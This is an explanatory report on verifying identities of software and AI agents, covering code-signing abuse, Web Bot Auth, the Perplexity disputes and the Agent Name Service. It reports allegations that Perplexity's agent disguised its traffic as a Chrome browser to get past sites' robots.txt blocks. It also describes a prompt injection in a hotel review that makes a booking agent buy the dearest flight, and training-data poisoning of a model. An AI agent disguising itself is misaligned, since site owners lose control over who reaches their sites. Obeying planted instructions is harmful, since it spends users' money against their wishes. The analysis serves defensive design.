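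Malware signed with stolen keys took longest to detect. The genuine publisher may not know about the theft, and 78% of the stolen certificates continued to appear on harmless software. Revoking one of these certificates can therefore break an innocent company's products.

Invented companies were concentrated in Russia, Armenia and Vietnam, although Armenia ranked only 85th and Vietnam 48th among the countries of legitimate signers. CAs rely partly on local company records to check applicants, so a careful CA can still accept a false company if the country's records are poor.

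### Fox Tempest and the DigiCert support desk

Microsoft's signing service, now called Artifact Signing, verifies a customer's identity and issues certificates that last three days. Zhao and colleagues found so little abuse of Microsoft's certificates in data ending in 2024 that they thought Microsoft might be highly effective at preventing it. But in 2025, researchers found the service's certificates on malware that stole passwords and cryptocurrency. ChannelE2E's *Malware Code-Signed Using Microsoft Trusted Signing Service* attributes criminals' move to Microsoft's service partly to convenience.

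Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a group that had been selling code signatures since at least May 2025. Customers uploaded malware to a website and received it back signed. The group opened hundreds of accounts and created more than a thousand certificates, very probably with stolen identities from the US and Canada. One customer used the service to sign fake Microsoft Teams installers, bought advertisements to reach people searching for the program, and in some cases later installed ransomware.

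The three-day limit gave little protection, because files signed in that time could keep their valid signatures afterwards. Microsoft revoked over a thousand certificates, and in May 2026 it seized the group's website and announced a lawsuit. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) reports that customers complained about losing access, but also that the group tried to move them to another company's signing service.

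In April 2026, a different attacker got certificates without passing any identity check. The attacker sent DigiCert's support staff a malicious file disguised as a screenshot, then used an infected computer to enter the support portal. SecurityWeek reports that support staff could see the codes customers use to collect the certificates they have ordered. A code and an approved order were enough to obtain an EV code-signing certificate. *DigiCert Misissuance via Support-Channel Compromise* (NewMaxx, 2026), a summary of the company's final report, says that the attacker signed malware with 27 certificates. An outside researcher alerted DigiCert, which revoked those and 33 others as a precaution. According to SANS, a security training organisation, DigiCert backdated the revocations to the day of issue, so files the attacker had already signed also became invalid.

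The attack would have worked even if DigiCert had vetted all of these customers perfectly, because the attacker had collected certificates that identified real customers.

### What a vetted identity costs a criminal

Vetting makes crime more expensive. Fox Tempest offered plans at $5,000, $7,500 and $9,000, while DigiCert charges legitimate customers $539 for a one-year organisation-validated code-signing certificate. Part of the difference is profit and convenience, but part probably reflects the difficulty of passing an identity check under somebody else's name. Carroll, who had no reason to hide his identity, paid only $177 for his web certificate.

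Whether the price deters anyone depends on what a signature is worth. Let $C$ be the price, $G$ the gain from a successful attack, and $\Delta q$ the amount by which the signature raises the probability of success. Buying it pays when

$$\Delta q \times G > C$$

The table applies this to two invented cases, a $500,000 ransom and a small fraud that earns $100 per victim. Carroll's certificate could not sign software, so the first row shows only what a cheap vetted identity would mean for an attacker.

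| Identity | Price | Increase in success needed for the ransom | Extra victims needed for the small fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll's company and EV certificate | $177 | 0.04 percentage points | 2 |
| DigiCert certificate, one year | $539 | 0.11 percentage points | 6 |
| Fox Tempest, cheapest plan | $5,000 | 1 percentage point | 50 |
| Fox Tempest, dearest plan | $9,000 | 1.8 percentage points | 90 |

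A price of several thousand dollars could price out many small fraudsters, but a ransomware group could easily afford it. This fits Microsoft's observation that Fox Tempest's customers included several ransomware groups and that the service earned millions.

Revocation matters more when identities are expensive. If a $5,000 identity lasts 25 days, the criminal pays $200 a day. If the CA revokes it after two days, the cost rises to $2,500 a day. Criminals seem to plan for such losses, since 84% of the malware certificates obtained under false identities lasted one year, compared with 29% of those on legitimate software. But CAs don't revoke often enough to exploit this. Zhao and colleagues found that CAs had revoked only 17.6% of the certificates used for malware, a smaller share than the 24% (27 of 111) in the 2017 study.

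A verified name also helps investigators link crimes. Zhao and colleagues grouped certificates that had the same key or nearly the same company name, and found that 59% of the abused certificates belonged to a holder with more than one. Criminals try to avoid being linked by changing "LLC" to its Russian equivalent, replacing a capital I with a small l, or using a different space character that looks the same on screen. In one case, Sectigo revoked two certificates after antivirus programs detected the malware, then issued 16 more to the same attacker, even though its identity checks had produced the evidence needed to refuse.

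Requiring AI agents to have a vetted operator would protect a shop best against abuse that earns little per identity, such as creating thousands of accounts to collect a sign-up discount. It would also give the shop a company to sue, unless the operator had used a stolen identity. Certificate expiry would help more than it does with software, because the shop checks a signed request when it arrives and can reject an expired one.

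A good record under a verified name does not rule out later abuse. Zhao and colleagues describe a certificate issued in 2016 whose holder signed more than 60 harmless programs before signing malware, including a sample linked to the hacking group APT27. Similarly, a shop could raise an operator's spending limit after 60 honest orders and then be defrauded.

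## Web Bot Auth and agents that sign their web requests

A shop can count 60 honest orders in an operator's favour only if it knows the same operator sent them all. Sites have never had a good way to know this about automated visitors, which now make more than 57% of web requests, as Rijo notes in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (2026).

A site can look at the user-agent string, a line of text in each request that names the software making it. The software writes this line itself, so anyone can copy another company's. Even an honest agent that drives a copy of the Chromium browser may have to give the misleading name "Chromium" for pages to display properly. The site can also check which internet address the request came from, but many agents run on rented cloud servers whose addresses belong to the cloud platform. Buying a private block of addresses is expensive, and the block may come with a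 bad reputation from its previous owner.

Web Bot Auth is the IETF's attempt at a better way to authenticate automated traffic. An agent signs its requests with a private key, and the site checks each signature against a public key the operator has published. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the working group's current draft, dated 1 September. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google.

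### One signed request

Suppose Ana has asked Fetcher's agent to look at a kettle. The exchange runs as follows:

1. In advance, Fetcher generates a key pair and publishes the public key in a file at fetcher.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory. Internet standards reserve ".well-known" paths for the operator of the domain, so a key there has the operator's backing.
2. The agent writes a request for the kettle page, lists the parts that the signature will cover, and signs them with the private key.
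3. The shop reads in the request where Fetcher publishes its keys. Unless it already has a recent copy of the file, it downloads one over an encrypted connection.
4. The shop finds the right key in the file, rebuilds the signed text from the request it received, and checks the signature and the times.

The request might look like this, with long values shortened and line breaks added:

```
GET /kettles/42 HTTP/1.1
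Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://fetcher.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
                       "signature-agent";key="sig1");
                 created=1796115600;expires=1796115900;
                 keyid="NFcWBst6...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:gHzpLNeH...:
```

| Part | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | Names the site where Fetcher publishes its keys |
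| @method, @authority, @path | Tie the signature to a GET request, to shop.example and to this page |
| created, expires | Limit the signature to five minutes, from 09:00 UTC on 1 December 2026 |
| keyid | Identifies the key by a fingerprint computed from the key itself |
| tag | Marks this as a Web Bot Auth signature |
| Signature | The signature over everything listed in Signature-Input |

This example is stricter than the draft requires. An agent has to sign only the site's name and the Signature-Agent entry, and the recommended maximum lifetime for a signature is 24 hours. Anyone who got a copy of such a minimal signature, for example from a proxy's records, could use it to request any page on shop.example until it expired.

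Even the stricter version doesn't cover the body of a request, where an order form puts the quantity and the delivery address. An agent can add a hash of the body to the signed parts, but Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages. So a shop that receives a signed order should check whether the signature covers the body before assuming Fetcher signed the delivery address.

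The draft also requires the shop to look up a saved key and its address as a pair. Suppose a criminal publishes a key at crook.example and sends the shop one honestly labelled request, so that the shop saves the key. The criminal then signs a second request with the same key but names fetcher.example as the source. If the shop looks up saved keys by fingerprint alone, it will find the key, verify the signature and attribute the request to Fetcher. Fetcher could not stop this by changing its own keys, because the shop never downloads Fetcher's file.

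### What the shop has learned

If the check succeeds, the shop knows three things about the request:

- Somebody with a private key that matches one published at fetcher.example signed the covered parts.
- Whoever controls fetcher.example vouches for that key.
- The request belongs with any earlier ones that the shop verified under the same address. The identifier is the address of the key file, so Fetcher can replace its keys without losing its record.

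The shop still doesn't know who controls fetcher.example, which user the agent is working for, what that user asked for, or which running copy of the agent sent the request. It also can't tell a fresh request from a replayed one unless it keeps track of signatures it has already seen. Meunier and Major write that a valid signature doesn't show who runs the agent, "whether the Agent is benign", or whether anyone authorised the request.

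In the 1992 logic, the key file is a handoff, in which fetcher.example says that a certain key speaks for it. The shop relies on an ordinary website certificate to establish that the file came from fetcher.example, so Web Bot Auth inherits the weaknesses of those certificates. If an intruder at a CA obtained a false certificate for fetcher.example and could divert the shop's connection, the intruder could supply a false key file. A phisher with a domain-validated certificate can also publish a valid key file.

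### The Signature Agent Card

An agent can add a header that states its intent and include the header in the signature. The signature then shows that Fetcher made the statement, but not whether it is true. The same limit applied to the sentence "I am only comparing prices" in the 1992 logic.

Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026) propose a fuller and more permanent form of self-description, the Signature Agent Card, in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*. The card is a small file where an operator can give its name, contact details, purpose for collecting data, the kind of content it wants, and how many requests it expects to send. In the May version, every field is optional, but a card must contain at least one. Nobody checks the answers before the operator publishes them. The example card is for a bot that looks for "Cat pictures" at an average of 10 requests a second and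 a maximum of 100.

Some of these statements are much easier for a shop to check than others.

| Statement on the card | How the shop could check it |
|---|---|
| Expected request rate | Count the requests |
| Addresses the agent usually visits | Compare them with the shop's logs |
| Obedience to robots.txt, a file in which a site asks bots to stay away from certain pages | See whether the agent requests those pages |
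| Whether a user or the operator's own schedule triggers requests | Look for patterns in timing, which a careful operator could imitate |
| Purpose for which the operator collects data | Little in the shop's logs would help |

Anyone who counts an agent's requests will catch an operator that lies about the rate, so the stated rate is fairly credible. But an accurate rate is compatible with many purposes. An agent with a stated average of 10 requests a second can make 864,000 requests a day, enough to copy the entire catalogue of a shop with 50,000 product pages 17 times.

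The purpose matters more to the shop, but the operator carries it out on its own computers after the data has left the shop. An honest comparison service and a company building a price database for competitors could publish identical cards. The stated purpose is informative only if the dishonest company has a reason not to make the same claim. A large company might fear a lawsuit, a regulator or an employee who talks to a journalist, and a public card would be useful evidence against it. Somebody who registered a domain last week has much less to lose. An outside auditor could examine what the operator does with the data, but the shop would then be relying on the audit rather than the card.

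The working group seems to want to leave stated purposes out of its work. The WebBotAuthN Working Group's *DRAFT Charter* puts "a vocabulary for the intents of bots" outside its scope, along with sharing bots' reputations between sites. The main draft's early example of a signed request had a purpose field, which the editors later removed. The card is a separate proposal by individuals, and it borrows its vocabulary for purposes from another IETF group.

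### Who signs, who checks, and who can shut an agent out

*web-bot-auth* (Elimelech, 2026) lists OpenAI, Akamai and Amazon's web firewall as users of the protocol. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests. Akamai and Amazon's firewall sit in front of other companies' websites and check the signatures on incoming requests. Cloudflare does the same, and runs a "Signed agents" programme for agents that authenticate this way and a "Verified bots" programme for bots it recognises.

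Signing is far from universal. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers, Loosemore (2026) writes that some cloud-based agents now sign their traffic, while other agents work inside the customer's own browser or app and may look exactly like the customer.

The draft charter warns against creating "any new 'choke points' around the identity of non-browser clients". In theory, the protocol avoids them well. An operator needs a domain and a key file, but doesn't need permission from any new authority. Anyone can also publish a registry, because it is only a list of addresses for finding cards.

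But a site still has to decide what to do with a valid signature from an operator it doesn't know, and many sites leave that decision to the company that filters their traffic. If a handful of these companies protect most of the sites an agent needs, a new operator has to get onto each company's list for its agent to be useful. An operator missing from a list can sign every request correctly and still be blocked. These companies also help write the standards. Cloudflare employs an editor of the main draft and two of the card's three authors, and Amazon employs the third. That may reflect who has the relevant experience, but a small operator would have reason to watch the process closely.

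### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare used this kind of power against Perplexity, whose AI answers questions using material from the web. Cloudflare accused Perplexity of crawling sites that had disallowed its bots. Perplexity had two declared bots, each with its own user-agent string. According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked them, requests arrived from other IP addresses with the user-agent string of Chrome on a Mac.

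To test Perplexity, Cloudflare registered new domains that no search engine had indexed, used robots.txt files to ask all bots to stay out, and then asked Perplexity's service about them. The answers contained details of the sites' content. Cloudflare attributed three to six million disguised requests a day to Perplexity, on top of 20 to 25 million declared ones. It removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the disguised traffic for its customers. In the same post, it praised OpenAI for respecting robots.txt and for signing the ChatGPT agent's requests.

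Perplexity replied that fetching a page because a user has just asked about it is different from crawling, which means collecting pages in advance to build an index. It also said that the millions of disguised requests came from BrowserBase, a company that rents out automated browsers to many customers, and that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed them to Perplexity. Perplexity said its own use of BrowserBase was fewer than 45,000 requests a day.

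The test domains are good evidence that Perplexity's service obtained pages whose owner had asked bots to stay out. They are weaker evidence of how many of the disguised requests came from Perplexity, because that figure depends on how Cloudflare classified traffic across its network.

Signatures could have answered part of the second question. If BrowserBase had signed its requests, a site would at least have known that they came from BrowserBase. The current draft also allows two signatures on one request, one from the agent and one from the rented browser that carries it out. With both, a site could have directly counted how many of the requests were Perplexity's.

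That only works if everyone involved wants to sign. A valid signature can show that a request came from Perplexity, but neither a signature nor its absence can show that a request didn't come from it, since a company can sign some of its traffic and leave the rest unsigned. Meunier and Major accept this, and think an unsigned request reveals nothing about its sender, including whether it is automated, comes from a human or is evading anything. Most unsigned traffic is innocent for now, but their view may eventually be too cautious. If nearly all honest agents come to sign, an unsigned request that is plainly automated will start to look suspicious, much as pages without HTTPS did.

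Perplexity's argument about fetching and crawling concerns what sites are entitled to refuse. The Signature Agent Card has a field where an operator can describe itself as a "fetcher" or a "crawler". If Perplexity had published a card describing itself as a "fetcher", both companies could have agreed that the description was accurate and still disagreed about whether a fetcher must obey robots.txt.

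### Amazon's lawsuit over the Comet shopping agent

Perplexity also makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Users logged in to their own Amazon accounts can ask the Assistant to find and buy things there. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar Californian law, according to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* Amazon also accused Perplexity of passing the agent off as an ordinary Chrome browser.

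In March 2026, a district court found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' password-protected accounts without Amazon's permission, and issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals threw out the injunction on 4 August.

The appeal turned on which computers communicate with which. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, gives the court's account of how the Assistant works:

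1. The browser, running on the user's computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions about where to go next.
4. The browser carries them out, again from the user's computer.

In this account, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The law punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges treated the Assistant as a tool and concluded that it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. Amazon had argued that an agent does far more than a traditional browser, while Perplexity had compared the Assistant to Safari filling in an address at checkout. The court didn't choose between these descriptions. It held only that receiving screenshots and sending instructions does not in itself count as accessing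 Amazon's servers. EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief supporting Perplexity, called this conclusion legally and technically right.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider, and the court refused on 10 September. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the August opinion, in which Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

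Later in September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon had filed an amended complaint. Amazon now says that Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. The August ruling depended on an account of what those servers do, so an error in that account could matter a great deal. Amazon had meanwhile blocked Meta's AI, Muse, from its store.

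The August ruling left Amazon free to set rules for agents in its terms of service. To enforce those rules by technical means, Amazon has to recognise agents. Comet's requests come from the customer's own computer, internet address and login. A signature would make the agent easy to recognise, but Perplexity has little reason to add one if Amazon would use it to block the agent. Operators will tend to sign requests if sites treat signed agents better than ordinary customers, and to leave them unsigned if sites treat signed agents worse.

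Signing would also be technically awkward for an agent like this. If Perplexity put a private key into every copy of Comet, anybody could install the browser, extract the key and sign as Perplexity. Keeping the key on Perplexity's servers would be safer but slower, because each browser would have to get a signature from them before each request. Amazon would then see Perplexity's signature on requests that, on the court's reasoning, the user makes.

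### Scripts with an agent's key, and stolen keys

Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, point out that a simple script can use an authenticated agent identity as well as an AI model can, so a site that welcomes signed agents can't assume a model is behind the signature. They compare this to user accounts, where a correct password shows control of the account, but a program can enter it as easily as a person. The difference matters to a site that has opened a form or a queue to agents. A model uses computing power on each submission, which limits how many it sends, while a script needs very little and can send junk that the site's users, or their own agents, then have to read.

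As a remedy, Xu and Li propose a reversed CAPTCHA, a test that language models pass and simple programs fail. The site fills a story template with randomly chosen names and values, keeps a record of the facts, and asks a question whose answer it can calculate from them. The visitor sees only the story and the question. In their evaluation, eight language models got 96.5% of the answers right, using an average of 1,647 extra tokens, the small chunks of text that models process.

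They also tried to tell visitors apart by behaviour alone, using 720 recorded visits to shopping sites by twelve people, six kinds of bot and three kinds of agent. Four classifiers, using 40 features of the traffic, identified the type of visitor with an average accuracy of 95.8%. With so few people and programs in the sample, it's hard to know how well this would work on the open web.

Passing the test shows that a model took part at that moment. The visitor could still be a script that sent the question to a model and submitted the answer, or an AI model working for a thief. If a million tokens cost $1 (an invented but plausible price), answering a million challenges would cost about $1,650, which would discourage some spam but hardly deter a well-funded attacker.

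A thief may also sign with a stolen key, and the draft has no way to revoke one. If Fetcher learns that an intruder has copied its private key, it can only remove the matching public key from its file and wait for sites to download the new version. The draft's example file lets sites keep a copy for 24 hours, so the intruder could keep signing as Fetcher for up to a day after the removal. Shorter signature lifetimes don't help, because the intruder can make new signatures with the key.

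An intruder who could knock the key file offline might keep a removed key working for longer than that day. Under the draft, a site that can't reach the file should keep using the keys it already has. This is sensible, because otherwise a brief outage at Fetcher would disable all of Fetcher's agents everywhere.

The larger delay is likely to come before Fetcher notices anything, as with stolen code-signing keys. If shops complained, Fetcher might learn of a theft sooner than a software publisher would, but the draft doesn't require a public log where anyone could check for false keys published under Fetcher's name.

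### Rate limits, blocking and the case for judging behaviour

The summary of Reyzelman's *Intent, Not Identity* (2026) says the identity layer now being built for agents will tell you "who's knocking" but not "whether to open the door." DataDome makes a similar argument for bot detection, which it sells. It says authentication can establish that a credential is legitimate at one point in time, but doesn't detect a verified agent that later acts maliciously or outside its intended scope. A site therefore has to keep watching what each agent does. Even Akamai, which checks signatures for its customers, describes the protocol as verifying origin, not defining trust.

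Still, a site can judge behaviour much more easily when it can link that behaviour to a reliable name. Suppose a shop allows each internet address 100 requests a minute. A scraper that spreads its work over 1,000 addresses can make 100,000 requests a minute without any single address looking unusual. If the scraper signs its requests, the shop can count them together and apply one limit. specification.website's *Web Bot Auth* gives two more uses: letting a partner's agent past a paywall and slowing down crawlers that the site trusts less. The site can do all of this without knowing the visitor's intent, as long as it can recognise the visitor.

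These uses mostly help with operators that want sites to recognise them. Meunier and Major write that nothing stops an agent from abandoning one address and setting up another, and that the protocol is meant for honest clients. A block hurts Fetcher if it has customers who expect it to work at shop.example, but is only a nuisance to a criminal with a supply of cheap domains.

The draft also lets an agent keep its keys at an ordinary page address, so one person could publish a hundred key files on one website and appear as a hundred agents without buying more domains. The shop could count them all as one by looking only at the domain. But on a platform that hosts pages for many unrelated people, it would then punish some of them for what others did. Phishing on free hosting platforms creates the same problem.

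A limit on a shared agent can also be unfair. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes agents that act for millions of people while websites see only the intermediary. If one of Fetcher's users abuses the shop, blocking Fetcher shuts out Ana too. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports a partial solution: the operator can send a hashed user ID, a scrambled code that stands for one account, so the site can act against that account alone. A new coalition, whose members Rijo says are unnamed, is taking agent identity to the IETF.

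That would make blocking fairer but reduce users' privacy. Meunier and Major advise against tying signing keys to individual people because sites could use them for tracking. A user code that is the same at every site raises a similar worry, since two shops could compare their records and find that they share a customer. If the operator gives each site a different code, the shops can't match their records as easily, but they also can't warn each other about a fraudster.

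None of this applies to an agent that runs inside a customer's browser and doesn't sign its requests. Loosemore's checklist for signed agents begins "No signature, no entry", a rule that stops only software that identifies itself as software. For everything else he recommends safeguards on the action itself, such as a spending cap, a receipt, a way to undo the purchase, and a fresh "are you sure?" sent to the person. These work the same way whether Ana, her agent or a hijacked copy of it is placing the order. The confirmation has to reach Ana somewhere the agent can't answer it for her, because an agent that controls her browser can click any confirmation button that appears there.

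## The Agent Name Service and its certificates tied to domain names

The Agent Name Service (ANS) has a public log, which Web Bot Auth lacks. It also suits a different situation, in which agents from two companies identify each other before doing business.

*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design. It is an individual submission to the IETF, posted as a draft in April and due to expire in October. Courtney works at GoDaddy, which sells domain names and certificates and runs a registry based on the design. A longer design document in GoDaddy's code repository, *Agent Name Service*, covers the same system and describes its limits more openly.

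### One registration

Suppose a supplier wants to register the agent that sends its invoices. The agent's address is invoices.supplier.example, and the supplier calls the current software version 1.0.0.

1. The supplier creates its keys and sends a request to a registration authority. The request must include the agent's domain name, a version number, an address where other agents can reach it, and an application for an identity certificate.
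2. The registration authority checks that the supplier controls the domain, with the same kind of automated test that CAs use for domain-validated certificates. According to GoDaddy's developer documentation, the company automates this step for GoDaddy domains.
3. The registration authority obtains two certificates. A public CA issues an ordinary server certificate for invoices.supplier.example, unless the supplier already has one. A private CA issues the identity certificate, which contains the agent's full ANS name, ans://v1.0.0.invoices.supplier.example.
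4. The registration authority signs a record of the registration and submits it to a transparency log. The record includes the name, the fingerprints of both certificates and the method used to check the domain.
5. The supplier receives the certificates and publishes a set of DNS records that the registration authority has specified.

The main DNS records might look like this, with long values shortened:

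```
_ans.invoices.supplier.example         TXT
    "v=ans1; version=v1.0.0; p=a2a; url=https://invoices..."
_ans-badge.invoices.supplier.example   TXT
    "v=ans-badge1; version=v1.0.0; url=https://log..."
_443._tcp.invoices.supplier.example    TLSA
    3 0 1 d2b71bc0...
```

Other agents use the first record to learn which protocol this agent uses and where to find its description. The second record points to the log entry, and the third contains a fingerprint of the server certificate.

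ANS needs two certificates because an agent's ANS name changes when its software changes, while its domain name stays the same. Industry rules also bar public CAs from putting ans:// names in web certificates. The private CA can include them, but its root isn't in any browser's root store, so other agents' operators have to install that root.

The supplier should register a new version whenever it changes the agent's code, model weights, prompts or tool permissions. An ANS name therefore identifies a version of the software at a domain. If the supplier runs a thousand copies of version 1.0.0, they all share the name, so it can't be used to answer McGuinness's question of which copy did something.

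### Bronze, Silver and Gold

An agent that contacts the invoicing agent can check it at three levels. The level describes what the caller checked, so two callers can reach different levels for the same agent.

| Tier | What the caller checks | Attacker this adds protection against |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | The server certificate, as a browser would | Somebody with no valid certificate for the domain |
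| Silver | Also that the certificate matches the fingerprint in DNS | An intruder at a CA who has issued a false certificate |
| Gold | Also that the log contains a matching registration | Somebody who has replaced both the certificate and the DNS record but hasn't registered the change |

Silver addresses the DigiNotar problem, since the intruder's certificate for google.com would not have matched a fingerprint that Google had published. Silver depends on DNSSEC, which adds signatures to DNS records. If a supplier's domain lacks DNSSEC, the registration authority warns the supplier but registers the agent anyway, and callers then fall back to Bronze. A caller that can't reach the log may fall back to Silver and record the fallback. That might be acceptable for looking up a price, but an agent about to send a large payment should stop instead.

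Gold adds less protection than it seems to against someone who has taken over the supplier's DNS account. The hijacker can pass the domain check, register a "new version" of the agent and get a genuine log entry. If the hijacker does this from a different customer account, the draft treats the conflict as a change of owner and requires the registration authority to revoke the supplier's own registration. That rule makes sense if the domain has been sold, but not if it has been hijacked. The supplier could still discover what had happened by monitoring the log.

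### The $50,000 invoice, four times

Both documents open with the same example. Someone tells a company's payment agent to send $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent, and the payment agent has to decide whether the agent it reaches really belongs to that supplier.

| Check | Impostor without the domain | Impostor with a lookalike domain | Hacked supplier | Dishonest supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
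| Bronze: valid certificate | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Silver: certificate matches DNS | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Gold: registration in the log | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Domain matches the one in the payer's own records | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |

ANS works well against an impostor that doesn't control the domain it claims. An impostor claiming to be invoices.supplier.example can't pass the domain check, so no honest CA will issue it the certificate. If it gets one from a hacked CA and diverts the connection, it passes the Bronze check but fails the other two.

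Suppose an impostor registers the lookalike domain supplier-invoices.example, turns on DNSSEC, and completes the five steps honestly. The impostor then passes every check up to Gold. Courtney and colleagues point out that a domain-validated certificate wouldn't expose this impostor, but the minimum check for an ANS registration establishes no more than such a certificate does.

The *Agent Name Service* design document acknowledges this and responds that the impostor "starts cold", because the real supplier's transaction history belongs to a different domain. That helps a payer who has dealt with the supplier before, although that payer could also just compare the two domain names. It doesn't help with a first payment, since an honest new supplier has no history either.

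A payer could ask for a certificate that names the company, or for the company's Legal Entity Identifier, an international code for organisations, but both are optional in ANS. The original proposal, *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), had the registration authority validate the applicant's legal entity, but in version 2 the public CA does any such vetting. Even with a vetted company name, the payer needs to know which company to expect, as Carroll's "Stripe, Inc" showed.

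The link to the company is even weaker if a hosting platform runs the invoicing agent at an address like supplier-invoicing.platform.example. The domain check then confirms that the platform controls its own domain, but it doesn't verify anything about the supplier.

An intruder who controls the supplier's server can use the private keys on it to send an invoice that asks for payment to the intruder's bank account. The certificate, DNS record and log entry are all genuine. An instruction planted in a document the agent reads could have the same effect, even without control of the server.

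Once the supplier notices, it can ask for revocation. The private CA is meant to publish a revoked identity certificate's status within five minutes, but the payer may never see that certificate. In the ANS handshake, the calling agent presents its identity certificate and the answering agent presents its server certificate. Because the payer is making the call, a Bronze or Silver check could still pass until a public CA separately revokes the server certificate. A payer would find out sooner by asking the log for the agent's current status, but not by relying on a saved receipt from the log, which never expires and shows only that the agent was once registered. The designers have proposed a short-lived status token to accompany the receipt.

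A dishonest supplier may be a real company with its own domain that bills for goods it doesn't intend to deliver. It has no reason to fake anything that ANS checks. Courtney and colleagues also mention a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly changes its model. That supplier is supposed to register a new version, but it chooses the version number itself. The design document describes the version as a label that is "not a cryptographic binding to the running code", and acknowledges that the protocol can't detect a change the supplier doesn't declare.

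ANS would still be useful after a fraud like this. The design calls for agents to sign each transaction with the identity certificate's key, so the supplier couldn't plausibly deny having sent the invoice. If the supplier had been hacked, the signature would still point to it, and the innocent supplier would have to show that somebody else had used its key.

The payer could catch many hacked suppliers by calling a known telephone number and having a person confirm any new bank account before paying into it. This check would not catch a dishonest supplier, who would confirm the account.

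### What the designers leave out

GoDaddy's repository also contains *A Layered Security Analysis*, which works through attacks on a chain of travel-booking agents. In one, a rival poisons a model's training data so that the model recommends a dangerous tour operator. In another, a hotel review contains a hidden instruction to book the most expensive flight. Its comment on attacks against the model is that "Secure connections carry corrupted decisions." The defenses it proposes are mainly a separate trust score and evidence about the software that is running. The draft leaves proof of what code is running to future work.

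An attacker could create fake identities in bulk more easily than the analysis suggests. Its example is an attacker who tries to create 10,000 bogus tour providers, and it argues that the domain check makes this infeasible because each identity needs its own registered domain name. But ANS registers full hostnames, such as support.example.com, and the owner of a single domain can create any number of them. At the design's target capacity of 1,000 registrations an hour, one registration authority could process all 10,000 in ten hours. A rating service could group the fake providers by domain, as a shop can with Web Bot Auth's key files, or by the code that the registration authority assigns to each provider. The attacker could get around this by buying more domains and opening more accounts.

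Courtney and colleagues also state that their guarantees fail if the registration authority and the log's operator collude. One company may fill both roles. The proposed remedy is to publish the log's root hash regularly on a public ledger that neither party controls, which would expose any later rewriting of the log but not an entry that was false when the company first added it.

### Who issues, audits, watches and revokes

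| | Web certificates | ANS |
|---|---|---|
| Who may issue | CAs that browser and operating-system makers accept | Any organisation that sets up a registration authority and gets relying parties to install its private CA's root |
| Who audits the issuer | Outside auditors, backed by browser makers who can remove a CA | Outsiders can examine a public registry's practices, but the draft leaves a governing body to future work |
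| Who watches the log | Browser makers and monitoring services | Monitors that compare log entries with live DNS records, and anyone else who reads the log |
| Who revokes | The CA | The registration authority |
| Grounds for revoking | Stolen keys, mis-issuance and, at some CAs, phishing | The agent operator's request, or loss or change of control over the domain |

If ANS grows to include many registration authorities, its security will depend on the weakest of them, as the web's does. The security analysis gives the example of a faulty registration authority that issues an identity certificate for somebody else's agent, and another agent accepts the certificate. As a good partial defence, the supplier can publish the fingerprint of its real identity certificate in its own DNS, where the registration authority must not have permission to write that type of record. An intruder at the registration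 authority could then sign a false certificate but couldn't make the DNS match. This defence again requires DNSSEC and a caller that checks the fingerprint.

It is also weaker when one company does several of these jobs. If the supplier buys its domain, DNS hosting, server certificate and ANS registration from GoDaddy, the separation between them depends on GoDaddy's internal controls.

The ANS software kit installs the root certificates that an agent will trust, and the plan is for the kit to download them from a shared list of compliant registration authorities. Whoever maintains that list could punish a careless issuer, with much of the power that a browser maker has over CAs. The draft leaves open who will maintain it.

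The monitors look only for differences between what the log recorded and what is now online, such as a DNS record that points to a new address. They aim to detect a DNS change within 24 hours. The registration authority is not allowed to act on a single monitor's report, because a malicious monitor could otherwise disable honest agents. If several monitors agree and the authority confirms the mismatch, under the draft it publishes a notice that removes the agent from search indexes, while under the design document it only publishes a warning and the agent stays active.

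Neither response covers an agent that sends fraudulent invoices from an unchanged address. The registration authority doesn't judge behaviour, so the lookalike impostor could keep its registration after the fraud came to light. Let's Encrypt took a similar position on phishing, and some of its reasons apply here, since a registration authority sees very little of what an agent does. Payers therefore have to learn about fraud from somewhere else.

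### GoDaddy's promises and the first users

In a December 2025 headline, GoDaddy claimed that its agent marketplace "Tells You Which AI Agents You Can Trust". The registry alone can't support that claim, since the lookalike impostor and the dishonest supplier could both register. In the design document, a separate scoring service called the Trust Index helps the payment agent decide whether to send the $50,000.

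The descriptions of the version number conflict too. The introduction to GoDaddy's code repository, *Agent Name Service (ANS)*, says the certificate "records which code is running". In November 2026, GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, Sine (2026), similarly wrote in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* that ANS lets a business verify "whether its software matches its registered version". The design document contradicts both claims, because the registration authority records the version that the supplier declares and never inspects the program.

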